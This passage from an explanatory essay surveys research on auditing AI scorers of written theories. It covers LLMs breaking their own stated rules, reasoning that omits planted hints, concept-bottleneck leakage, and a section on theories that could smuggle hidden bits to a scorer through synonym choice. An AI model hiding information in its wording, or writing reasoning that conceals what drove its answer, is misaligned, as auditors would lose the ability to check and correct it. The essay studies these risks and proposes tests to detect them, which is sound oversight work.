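GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its own rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with a familiar color. In one case, its output set a threshold of 50%, described the apple as mostly white, and gave the answer "red". Four of the five models named a color for 15–25% of the familiar objects that had no coloring, but not for the shapes.

When Nemitz and colleagues asked for the percentage of colored pixels, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the truth, so mismeasurement doesn't explain GPT-5-mini's failures. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B tended to overestimate, which may explain some of their failures. The drawings of familiar objects also contain more black lines than the shapes do, but the models still followed their rules less often on familiar objects after the researchers matched for this. The gap was 5 percentage points for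 Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 to 32 for the other four.

The study's 173 human participants seem only moderately faithful to the thresholds they stated. Those who gave a threshold before seeing any drawings said 60% on average, but switched from "white" to the color at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this gap to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a color covers, but the overestimation they cite is 10–20%, less than the gap here. Faithfulness stays above 80% if they judge people by the threshold at which they switched, but that test is generous because the new threshold comes from the same answers it is used to judge. The comparison between familiar objects and shapes is more convincing. People differed by only about 2 points between the two, so knowing that apples are red hardly affected whatever rule they were following.

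The models' rules also changed with the picture. Qwen's stated threshold rose from 30% for uncolored objects to over 60% for fully colored ones. A system that can see the case while writing its theory can tailor the theory to it, which is a good reason to finalize the text before giving the scorer any data.

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), GPT-4 followed its own stated rules much more consistently. The model received lists of objects such as "medium blue rectangle", each labeled as "wudsy" (an invented word) or not, then stated the rule it had inferred and labeled the next set. Its labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time on 34 rules that need only "and", "or" and "not", and 95.5% of the time on a sample of 16 harder rules. Yet its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of the simpler rules and for none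 of the 78 harder ones.

This is close to ideal for an auditor, because anyone who read the rule could have predicted the wrong labels. Loo and colleagues infer that the stated rule and the labels come from a common internal representation. In one of their results, the text may even have steered the labels. Having to state a rule lowered GPT-4's accuracy late in the task from 98.7% to 93.4% on the simpler rules. This could have happened because the model began to apply a worse rule that it could put into words, but the change of prompt could also explain the drop.

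The results of the two studies are fairly consistent. The models mostly followed their rules when training gave them no prior about the answer, such as which rectangles are wudsy or what color a pentagon should be. They broke the rules when they recognized the apple, for which training had given them a prior.

A stated rule might also be a fluke of one run. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples and getting yes-or-no feedback. They took 100 rules that Qwen3-8B had generated and reran the model ten times from the same point in each conversation. The reruns agreed with the original rule 81.6% of the time, and for 88 of the 100 rules most of the ten agreed. The recorded rule is therefore usually the one the model generates most often. This check measures how stable the stated rule is, not whether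 the model's later outputs depend on it.

Written reasoning next to a score doesn't establish whether the score depends on what the theory says, either. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions given to 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These rates also depend on how the responses are classified, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

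### When training disagrees with the text

A scorer has to apply text that somebody else wrote. The closest common task is annotation, in which a model sorts documents into categories using written definitions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) shuffled the definitions in three political codebooks so that, for example, the description of a march might appear under the label "rally". A model that follows the definitions should switch labels accordingly.

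| Dataset | Mistral-7B follows the new definition | Mistral-7B keeps the original label |
|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.75% | 55.80% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% |
| Party platforms | 3.24% | 30.25% |

Most of the remaining answers matched neither. In a smaller test, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definitions about a quarter of the time on the first two datasets and never on the third.

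Training on the task made two smaller models more accurate but did little to make them follow the codebook's definitions more closely. In all six combinations of model and dataset, accuracy under the normal codebook rose, but when the definitions were shuffled, the models also gave the original labels more often, by 5 to 29 points. Use of the new definitions clearly rose in only one combination, by 2 points. This is a concern for likelihood scorers because developers would naturally train them on theories and data that belong together, and a scorer can do well on such pairs while hardly using the theories.

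Mishra and colleagues also found that worked examples in the prompt had more influence than definitions. When every definition had a new label and the examples kept the old ones, Mistral's score for following the new scheme was about 0.02 out of 1. Relabeling the examples to match raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. If a scorer's prompt contains earlier log entries with their outcomes, those entries may produce the effect that a reader attributes to the theory.

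A system that evaluates new theories will regularly have to score statements that contradict accepted opinion, and its scores matter most for those. The test is therefore still useful, even though an instruction to call a march a rally is odd and sticking to the ordinary meaning isn't unreasonable.

The experiment closest to likelihood scoring also uses a fixed case, a written criterion and a verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B decide whether answers to health questions met a criterion, then reversed the criterion and asked again. The verdict flipped in 16.8% of pairs for answers written by one model and 32.2% for answers written by another. When they kept the criterion and reversed the answer, the verdict flipped in 37.7% of pairs.

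These rates probably overstate the problem. Another small model wrote the reversals, which people checked only qualitatively, and reversing a criterion doesn't always reverse the verdict. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". The low rate for reversed answers also suggests that the judge was poor at the whole task. Still, Bagaria and colleagues found that a classifier that saw the criterion but not the answer could predict the verdicts better than chance. Some of this predictability may be harmless, since some criteria are harder to meet than others.

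Better models show the same pull, but less strongly. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on detecting toxic language. Adding definitions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the models' original errors, and high-confidence errors were the hardest to correct. Definitions from the wrong dataset changed the models' answers without lowering their stated confidence, so the confidence figures didn't show that the definitions were wrong for the task. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested reasoning from invented premises. Models without extra training scored 60–75% when a premise added something new, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when it contradicted what they had learned. Specialist subjects such as bearings may be easier. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere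 to Label Definitions?*, found that models relied more on their own concepts in general tasks and gained more from explicit definitions in specialist ones.

A model can answer correctly and still be pulled toward a word's familiar associations. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models a temporary definition, such as "doctor" means "forest", then compared the probability of the right answer, "forest", with that of the familiar associate, "hospital". The control was the same prompt with a bland word in place of "doctor". For Gemma-2-2B, the advantage of "forest" fell from about 16.6 nats with bland words to 8.0 with "doctor". The model still preferred the right answer by a wide margin, so an accuracy test would record a success. Across 11 models, the average loss ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 nats. If a scorer uses token probabilities directly, a loss of that size changes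 the likelihood by the same amount, and 2.2 nats was enough to reverse the decision about the pump.

Other results suggest that models do use the definitions they are given. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, models used a supplied word meaning about 75% of the time. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports that the model blended a redefinition with evidence from a later sentence, rather than obeying it as a fixed rule or ignoring it. Blending is sensible when a definition is uncertain, but a likelihood is the probability of the data assuming the theory is true. If the scorer discounts a theory for being implausible, it counts the implausibility in both the likelihood and the prior.

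### Text that helps without being read

Adding a theory to the prompt may improve predictions for reasons unrelated to its content. The classic demonstration uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP classifies pictures better if the captions include descriptions written by GPT-3, such as a waffle's "round shape". *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") and strings of random characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% with plain captions, 58.56% with the real descriptions and 58.57% with the nonsense.

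Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over many slightly different captions, which reduces the effect of any one caption's quirks. A system that averages predictions over ten written theories could benefit in the same way even if the theories were gibberish.

Later work found that the content of the descriptions can improve accuracy, though not always. *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) confirms that some descriptions contribute nothing or do harm. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) uses a test that removes the averaging effect, and finds that descriptions chosen to tell similar classes apart improve accuracy on seven datasets. One therefore has to rule out the averaging effect before attributing a gain to the content.

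### A battery of tests for the scorer

Six changes to the text, with the data fixed in all but the swap, would separate most of these possibilities.

| Test | What the auditor does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Rewords the theory | The score moves: wording affects it |
| Negation | Denies the theory's claim | The score stays: the network responds to the topic and misses the claim |
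| Minimal pair | Changes one decisive word, such as "cold" to "warm" | The score stays: that detail doesn't affect it |
| Swap | Scores each theory on another theory's data | Theories do no better on their own data: the score reflects general appeal |
| Nonsense | Substitutes random words of the same length | The score is as good: the gain didn't come from the content |
| Removal | Deletes the theory | The score is the same: the theory added nothing to what training supplied |

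The paraphrase test should come first, because it shows how noisy the scores are. If five rewordings of the bearing theory produce log-likelihoods spanning 2 nats, a difference of 2.2 nats between the bearing and the sensor is weak evidence. Even changes that look cosmetic can affect a model's judgments. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a grading scale while keeping the description of each level, then converted the grades back, and found that the models' judgments differed by more than random variation would explain.

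The negation test has an exact answer if the list of theories is complete and only one of them can be true:

p(D|not h) = (p(D) − p(h) × p(D|h)) ÷ (1 − p(h))

The first scorer's numbers for the pump give p(D) = 0.30, so the likelihood of the log if the bearing is not the cause should be (0.30 − 0.3 × 0.6) ÷ 0.7, or about 0.17. A scorer that returns 0.6 for both the bearing theory and its denial is reacting to the word "bearing". In practice the list is rarely complete, and "it isn't the bearing" doesn't specify another cause. Reversing a specific claim, as with the cold and warm starts, is a cleaner test.

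Minimal pairs can also test shades of meaning. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* changed "means" to "may mean", and use of the supplied meaning fell from 75% to 57%, with a drop for every model. Use should fall when the wording is less certain, and a network that matched only topic words wouldn't show this drop.

For the swap test, take two pumps with logs D₁ and D₂, and a theory that fits each, h₁ and h₂. The quantity to compute is

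log p(D₁|h₁) + log p(D₂|h₂) − log p(D₁|h₂) − log p(D₂|h₁)

If the scorer gives 3 extra nats to any theory written in confident engineering prose, that bonus is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Any advantage from one log being easier to predict cancels in the same way. A clearly positive result means the score depends on the match between the theory's text and the data. A result near zero is a bad sign only if the two theories make different predictions.

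The removal test is the hardest to interpret. If deleting the bearing theory changes nothing, the scorer may not be using the text, or it may already have learned in training to predict what the theory implies. A minimal pair can distinguish these cases. If the scorer uses the text, changing "cold" to "warm" will change its predictions, even if the original sentence added nothing to what it had learned.

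Political scientists already use tests like these. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) includes one that replaces informative labels with names like "LABEL_1" and another that swaps the labels. Both changes made Mistral-7B and Llama-8B less accurate. The tests require few resources, and an outsider can run them without seeing inside the network.

A pass is still limited evidence. A scorer could respond to every edit in the right direction but get the size of the change badly wrong. It could also fail on theories unlike the ones in the test. Even for similar theories, the test needs a fairly large number of reversals, because a scorer that misses 5% of them has about a 5% chance of passing 60 without a mistake. Models follow the text best when their training doesn't favor a different answer, so the test set also needs plenty of theories that contradict common knowledge.

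### Watching the theory inside the network

Editing the text shows whether it affects the score. Researchers can sometimes also trace where in the network the effect travels or is lost, using *activation patching*. As a network processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word at each layer. The researcher runs two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes.

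Wang did this with prompts that redefine a word as its opposite, such as "small" means "big". Wang copied activations from the version with a bland word at three positions: the defined word, its new meaning and the later question. This restored 92% to 106% of the right answer's lost advantage. When Wang instead took the activation for the new meaning from a different example and kept the other two patches, recovery fell in all 142 cases.

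An investigator could run the same kind of test on the pump scorer. They would score one log under the bearing theory and again under the sensor theory, copy the activations at the theory's words from the second run into the first, and check whether the first score moves toward the second. If it does, the network's internal representation of the theory influences the score, and the investigator can repeat the test layer by layer. This could distinguish a network that never represents "cold" from one that represents it but then overrides it with what it learned in training. Both would fail the same minimal pair, but developers would probably need to fix them differently.

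The evidence for this is still small in scale. Wang patched five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, partly because larger ones would have taken too much computation, and used single-token words in one prompt template. Copying activations near the start of the network is almost the same as editing the words, so it adds little. The activations from other examples usually carried both a different word and a different context, and Wang notes that the experiment can't fully separate the two. Wang also cites work that uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable parts, to detect and steer whether a model relies on its prompt or on its memory. A thirty-word theory scored against months of maintenance entries is much harder to study than a one-word definition. The method also requires access to the network's internals, which outside auditors often don't have.

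### Leaving the network nothing else to use

The best reply is that developers can force the score to depend on the theory's text. They can have a computer run the theory as a program, so that the predictions can't come from a language model's beliefs about pumps. If a language model has to do the scoring, developers can hide what the case is about by describing "component K" in "machine 4", so that the model has no ready answer from its training. The experiments support this, since models kept to their color rules better on pentagons than on apples, and Wang's bland words interfered less than "doctor".

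Running code works very well for theories about numbers. Jhaveri and colleagues had a language model translate announced rules into Python, and the verdicts from running that code matched a person's in 197 of 200 cases. But the translation takes labor. Loo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 draft the code for GPT-4's rules, then reviewed the rules by hand and revised the code where needed. Translation can also reintroduce prior knowledge, because a translator given an odd theory might write code for a more sensible one without flagging the change. And some theories can't be put into code at all.

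Hiding the subject causes a different problem, because it removes useful background knowledge along with the scorer's biases. "A worn bearing makes the shaft seize" doesn't mention that worn bearings get noisy, so the entry "sounded rough again this morning" counts as evidence only for a reader who knows that they do. A scorer that sees "a worn component K makes component M stop" can't apply this knowledge. The text supplies what the theory asserts, but nearly everything else that a likelihood depends on is background knowledge, and a network doesn't keep the two separate.

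Developers could write the background into the theory so that people can inspect it, but the text would become much longer. Under the length-based prior in the Scientist AI proposal, an extra 100 bits divides a theory's prior by about 10³⁰. This penalty cancels if every rival theory includes the same background, but not if one theory needs more explaining than another. An easier compromise is to score each theory twice, once with the real names and once with neutral ones. If the bearing theory leads by 2 nats with the real names but has no lead with the neutral ones, the lead depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, and developers can ask a mechanic whether it is true.

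## Extra information carried by readable layers

A readable layer can carry more information than its words express, and the rest of the system can learn to use the extra information. This fault, called *leakage*, is harder to notice than the opposite one, where a scorer ignores the words it is given. Researchers have measured leakage best in concept bottleneck models, which are much simpler than a system of written theories.

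A *concept bottleneck model* predicts in two steps. One network takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and gives a value to each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized". A second network, often a weighted sum, uses only those values to predict the *label*, here the species. People can read the values and correct them. If the first network misses the black wings, a birdwatcher can enter the right value and the second network will recompute its prediction.

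For each training example, developers have the input x, the true concepts c and the true label y. They can train the first network, g, and the second, f, in three ways:

| Training | First network minimizes | Second network minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept loss(g(x), c) | label loss(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | concept loss(g(x), c) | label loss(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | λ × concept loss(g(x), c) + label loss(f(g(x)), y) | the same sum |

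The concept loss penalizes wrong concept values, and the label loss penalizes wrong answers. In joint training, λ sets the weight of the concept loss. When λ is zero, the units in the middle layer still have concept names, but nothing in the training makes their values match those names.

### Two concepts and an OR

Suppose a network reads sensor recordings from a pump and reports two concepts, "bearing worn" and "voltage low". The pump stops if either is true. Each value should be the probability that the concept is present, but after joint training the network reports these values for the bearing:

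| Bearing worn? | Voltage low? | Pump stops? | Value for "bearing worn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.09 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.17 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.83 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.91 |

An engineer who rounds these values to 0 or 1 will find them correct every time. But the difference between 0.83 and 0.91 reveals whether the voltage is low, and the difference between 0.09 and 0.17 reveals whether a pump with a sound bearing will stop. The second network can predict every case correctly by testing whether this one number exceeds 0.13, without using the voltage concept.

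Now the engineer inspects a pump with a sound bearing and low voltage. The value of 0.17 looks like mild doubt, so the engineer replaces it with 0. The correction is accurate, but it causes the second network to wrongly predict that the pump will keep running.

Those values are invented, but *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of pattern in real models trained on an OR of two concepts. With λ = 1, the values for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the label, although rounding them gave essentially the same accuracy as a model without leakage. With λ = 0.01, the values followed the label more closely than the concept they were named after.

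### Why accurate concepts don't prevent it

The concept loss rewards values from which the concept can be recovered, but it has no term for any other information those values contain. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that, in the worst case, a concept's representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective. The label loss rewards any extra information that improves the answer.

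Two of Parisini and colleagues' models show how little concept accuracy guarantees. Both predicted every concept and label correctly on a set of computer-generated shapes. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, which were the same after rounding. The model trained with λ = 0.1 still predicted every label correctly, but the one trained with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points of label accuracy.

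Some leakage doesn't help with the task. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the middle layer reveals about facts that are not on the concept list, beyond what the true concepts reveal. In one image set, the middle layer of an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 21% of the uncertainty about an object's orientation, even though orientation was unrelated to the label. Neural networks often keep information that the task doesn't require, and the concept loss doesn't penalize them for keeping it.

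### Two ways to measure leakage

Parisini and colleagues base their scores on *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty, and *mutual information*, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a true concept c and its reported value ĉ, they define

concepts-task leakage = I(ĉ; y) ÷ H(y) − I(c; y) ÷ H(y)

This is the extra information about the label in the reported value. *Interconcept leakage* is the extra information that two reported values carry about each other:

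interconcept leakage = I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) ÷ √(H(ĉ₁) × H(ĉ₂)) − I(c₁; c₂) ÷ √(H(c₁) × H(c₂))

A negative result counts as zero, because it indicates a poorly learned concept. Averaging over concepts, or pairs of concepts, gives a score for the whole model.

If the four pump cases are equally common, the bearing's true state removes 38% of the uncertainty about whether the pump stops. The reported value removes all of it, so the concepts-task leakage is 0.62. The two true concepts are independent, and if the network reports the voltage as a plain 0 or 1, the interconcept leakage is 0.71.

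To test whether these scores matter in practice, Parisini and colleagues compared them with how well a model performs when a person corrects every concept. They measured the loss as the accuracy of a second network trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own second network when given true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this loss and concepts-task leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 for birds and 0.49 for skin lesions, the two sets of real images. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so the score is a useful warning for skin lesions but a poor substitute for trying the corrections. Concepts-task leakage still did better than an older score, the Oracle Impurity Score, on every dataset, and interconcept leakage did better on five of the eight.

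Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different definition, which takes all the concepts together:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The second measure is how much the reported values add about the label for somebody who already knows every true concept. For the pump it is zero, because the bearing and the voltage together determine whether the pump stops. The same model therefore scores 0.62 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and the engineer's correction still fails. The second measure detects information from outside the concept list, but not information that has moved from one concept to another. Such movement is enough to mislead anyone who reads or corrects the concepts one at a time. The measure is also hard to estimate from little data, and Makonnen and colleagues sometimes got negative estimates even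 though the true value can't be negative.

### A near-zero score that means nothing

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types by their body parts. Because the researchers wrote the rule that determines the types, they know which concepts matter. They computed both of Parisini and colleagues' scores for four kinds of model, in a single training run:

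| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model's concepts appear to carry by far the least extra information, but only because the model predicts the label directly from the image without using them. Once somebody corrects a concept, the model predicts from the concept values instead. When a language model wrote the concept list, correcting at most one concept per robot cut the model's accuracy from 84.5% to 67.6%.

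An auditor can therefore use leakage scores to establish that the values contain little beyond the concepts, but still needs other evidence that the answer depends on those values. The same problem arises when a model states a rule and then breaks it.

Skirzyński and colleagues use a simple test that covers more of this extra information. They round the model's own concept values to 0 or 1 and feed them back as if a person had entered them. This changes none of the concepts, so if accuracy falls, the model was using something other than the concepts. On the robots they tested this way, an ordinary model with the right list of concepts lost no accuracy with its own rounded values and gained 25.4 points with the true ones. A model with concepts written by a language model lost 7.8 points with either its own rounded values or the true ones. The energy-based model lost 42.3 points with its own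 rounded values. An auditor can run this test without knowing the true concepts, as long as the model accepts corrections.

### What makes a layer leak

Parisini and colleagues found four main causes of leakage. The most obvious is weak concept supervision, meaning a low λ. Raising λ reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, and if λ is above about 10, the model may fail to learn the task or start to leak more again.

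Leakage is also more likely when a representation can hold more information than the concept needs. "Worn" or "not worn" needs one bit, but a decimal number can hold many more. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities did, and raising λ helped them less. Concept embedding models have even more capacity because they represent each concept with a list of numbers. Stronger concept supervision in these models increased the information that each concept carried about the others. In earlier work, removing up to 90% of the concepts from such a model on bird photographs left its accuracy essentially unchanged.

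Missing concepts are probably the hardest cause of leakage to avoid. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumor looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. The model may learn to encode clues about the spread in the value for aggressiveness, and a doctor who corrects that value then changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to aggressiveness. When the researchers removed concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

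The last cause of leakage is a second network that is too simple for the task. If a pump stopped only when exactly one of two faults was present, no weighted sum of the two concepts could express the rule, so the first network would have to encode the combination in one of the values. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons when the task was too complicated for a weighted sum. This is a problem for auditors because developers usually choose a weighted sum to make the last step easy to read.

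### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. A model that has no concept for scales can't reliably recognize reptiles unless it gets the missing information some other way. Without leakage, the model gets more answers wrong and still can't fully explain the right answer, because the explanation needs a concept it lacks.

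Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The extra part of the representation must preserve what the input reveals about the label beyond the listed concepts, and whatever a concept contributes to the label must be in the part that changes when a person corrects that concept. Developers can encourage this by adding the label loss with every concept set to its true value to the training objective. This trains the model to make good use of both corrections and the extra information.

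Espinosa Zarlenga compared two models on bird photographs, with only 22 of the 112 concepts available. One was trained independently, and the other also had 500 unlabeled values in its middle layer. The independent model identified 47.6% of the birds and the larger model 73.3%, while their concept predictions were almost equally good. The larger model also improved when people corrected its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also listed the five middle-layer values with the largest weights for each species. The two models' lists shared 4.3 values on average, about as many as the lists of two independent models with different random starts (4.5). Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.0.

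Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without naming a test that could disprove this. The leaky model did as well or better on the usual measures (concept accuracy, response to corrections and sensible weights).

This shows convincingly that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond well to corrections, but it's less convincing as a defense of auditability. The 26 extra points come from 500 unnamed numbers, and the overlap of the largest weights doesn't measure the total influence of those numbers. If each of the 500 weights were a twentieth as large as each of the top five, they would still add up to five times as much as the top five. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a user can't fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but replies that this holds for any model with an incomplete list and that a partial explanation is still useful. Espinosa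 Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make corrections unreliable when conditions change.

Accuracy gains from correcting a model's concepts can also be misleading. A concept embedding model computes two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that, in two of five datasets, the list for the true answer contained more information about the label than the other list did after training with simulated corrections. Correcting such a model gives it more information about the label, so accuracy rises even if the model makes little use of the concept.

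### Remedies and their prices

The most thorough remedy combines binary concepts with independent training. Rounding to 0 or 1 erases the difference between 0.09 and 0.17, and a second network trained only on true concepts can't have learned to use anything else. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage close to zero in such models. Binary values alone aren't enough, since Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which binary concepts also leaked, though less. This could happen, for example, if the first network wrongly marked a rare concept as present whenever the input suggested a certain label, and a second network trained on its output learned the signal.

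This remedy makes gaps in the concept list visible. In Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmark, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was missing from the list. Even after every listed concept was corrected, the ordinary model got only 77% of those robots right, compared with 92% of the others. An auditor can trace these errors to the missing concept. In a leaky model, the same gap might not show until the hidden clue stopped working.

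Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty that pulls each representation toward a fixed value for its concept, which discourages any further variation. They measure leakage as the average share of uncertainty that the representations remove about task-related facts not on the concept list. Their results with a strong penalty vary a great deal between datasets.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalty |
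|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Where the penalty eliminated leakage, accuracy collapsed, so nearly all of the original accuracy came from information outside the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues reasonably treat the collapse as a finding about the ordinary models rather than a defect of the penalty. On everyday photographs, however, the penalty hardly reduced leakage.

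With a weaker penalty on the shapes, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly, even though the concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy. The values must still have carried the shape itself. The leakage measure missed this because it covered only the colors of the floor and wall.

Developers can also put the extra information in an explicit side channel, like the 500 unlabeled values. Parisini and colleagues warn that the second network may rely on the channel so heavily that the model is no better than an ordinary opaque network. But a separate channel is easy to test. An auditor could run each case twice, once normally and once with the channel's values set to their averages, and flag every answer that changes. For a guardrail on dangerous actions, a separate channel seems better than hidden leakage or a model that is wrong half the time.

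### Concepts written in words

Concept names in plain language don't prevent leakage either. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested models whose concept labels come from vision-language models, which judge whether a written description of each concept fits an image. On one task, detecting a red pill among colored shapes, the best of these models scored 0.96 out of 1, nearly as high as a model trained on expert labels. But its concept predictions, which a user would read as the explanation for its answers, scored only 0.31, against 0.99 for the expert-trained model, and its leakage was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

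Leakage wasn't universal. On bird photographs, all the models with machine-made labels scored 0.02 or less, while the expert-trained model scored 0.10. Debole and colleagues also suspect that longer concept lists help models partly because they can carry more leaked label information, even if some of the concepts are meaningless. A system with thousands of written theories could carry a lot of it.

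Skirzyński and colleagues found a sharper contrast in a single run on photographs of 25 bird species. The accuracy of a model with machine-made concept labels fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when they replaced all its concept values with the true ones. With the same replacement, the accuracy of a model trained on human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. Someone choosing between the models by their original accuracy would have picked the one whose concepts explained less.

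### Could a written theory carry a code?

The choice of synonyms in a theory written as a sentence can carry hidden information, as the decimals of a number can. For example, "a worn bearing makes the shaft seize" and "a worn bearing makes the shaft lock" mean the same thing. If a theory has ten places where either of two words would do, its wording can carry ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 messages. A prior based on length wouldn't penalize this if the synonyms are equally long.

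A few bits of extra information can be enough to change a decision. Each bit could give the scorer the outcome of one log entry to which it would otherwise have assigned a probability of 50%, which would double the likelihood. Four such bits would multiply it by 16. In the pump example, a factor of nine between the bearing and the sensor was enough to reverse the decision.

Joint training of the theory generator and the scorer would reward a code like this if the generator receives the data before writing the theory, if a single reward for accurate predictions trains both networks, and if the theory's plain meaning leaves something predictable unexplained. These conditions closely match those that make concept models leak. A low λ corresponds to training that doesn't separately reward plain meaning, and a missing concept corresponds to a theory that omits something relevant. Neither network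 would need to intend to deceive, just as the pump network needs no such intention to report 0.17.

Training the scorer separately on human-written theories and then freezing it would prevent the scorer and generator from developing a private code together. This is close to independent training and is consistent with the strict separation between generator and estimator that Fornasiere and colleagues propose. However, a generator that trains against a frozen scorer can still learn which phrasings the scorer overrates. If developers instead train the scorer on the generator's theories, as in sequential training, the scorer can learn whatever the generator's wording habits reveal.

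The claims about synonyms are extrapolated from experiments that measured fixed lists of concepts, mostly in images. None of those experiments looked for a code in free text. Theories are also safer than concept models, which produce new values for every input and can therefore encode extra information about each case. A theory is one text for many cases, and ten bits can't encode the outcomes of 10,000 future restarts. Testing on data that arrive after the text is final therefore removes most of the advantage of a code that memorizes outcomes. A code that conveys a general fact, such as "night shifts are worse", would still improve predictions on the new data.

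Written rationales for individual answers don't have this protection, because a model writes each one while looking at the case. If a rationale ends with "so the pump will stop", any reader can predict the answer from it, but that is no evidence that the reasons mattered. Deleting the conclusion may not be enough, since the earlier phrasing could also differ between the two answers. To test whether the phrasing reveals the answer, an auditor could remove the conclusion, replace the technical terms with neutral ones and check whether a separate classifier still predicts the answer.

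A theory can be tested for hidden information by having someone who hasn't seen the data restate it in their own words, which is the nearest equivalent to feeding a model its own rounded concepts. The system then predicts fresh cases from both versions. If the restatement removes a useful code hidden in the original wording, accuracy should fall consistently, whereas ordinary sensitivity to wording should raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it. A restatement can also lose real content, for example by turning "forty minutes after a cold start" into "soon after a cold start", so a person still has to compare the two texts before attributing a drop in accuracy to a code.

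## How the weighted theories are combined into one answer

The system has to combine the theories into one number, and a reader can't tell from their text how it does this. That would be true even if every theory's wording meant only what it seems to mean and every likelihood were right.

### Why nobody can write out the sum

Each open yes-or-no statement doubles the number of cases to add up. A hundred such statements give about 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases, which would take a computer adding a billion cases per second about 40 trillion years.

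If the statements form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before, a computer can sum over them one at a time with a few hundred multiplications. The sparse causal graphs hoped for in the 2025 Scientist AI proposal would reduce the computation in a similar way. But this helps less as more statements depend on each other, and it requires a fixed list. In the 2026 version of the design, a statement can be any true-or-false claim somebody could write in English, mathematics or code, so there is no practical list to sum over.

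The usual solution is *Monte Carlo* averaging, which draws theories at random in proportion to their posteriors and averages their predictions. With the first scorer's numbers for the pump, the average of 100 draws is typically within about 0.014 of the exact answer, 0.187. The error depends on the number of draws and on how much the predictions vary, but not on how many theories exist, so sampling can handle enormous sums.

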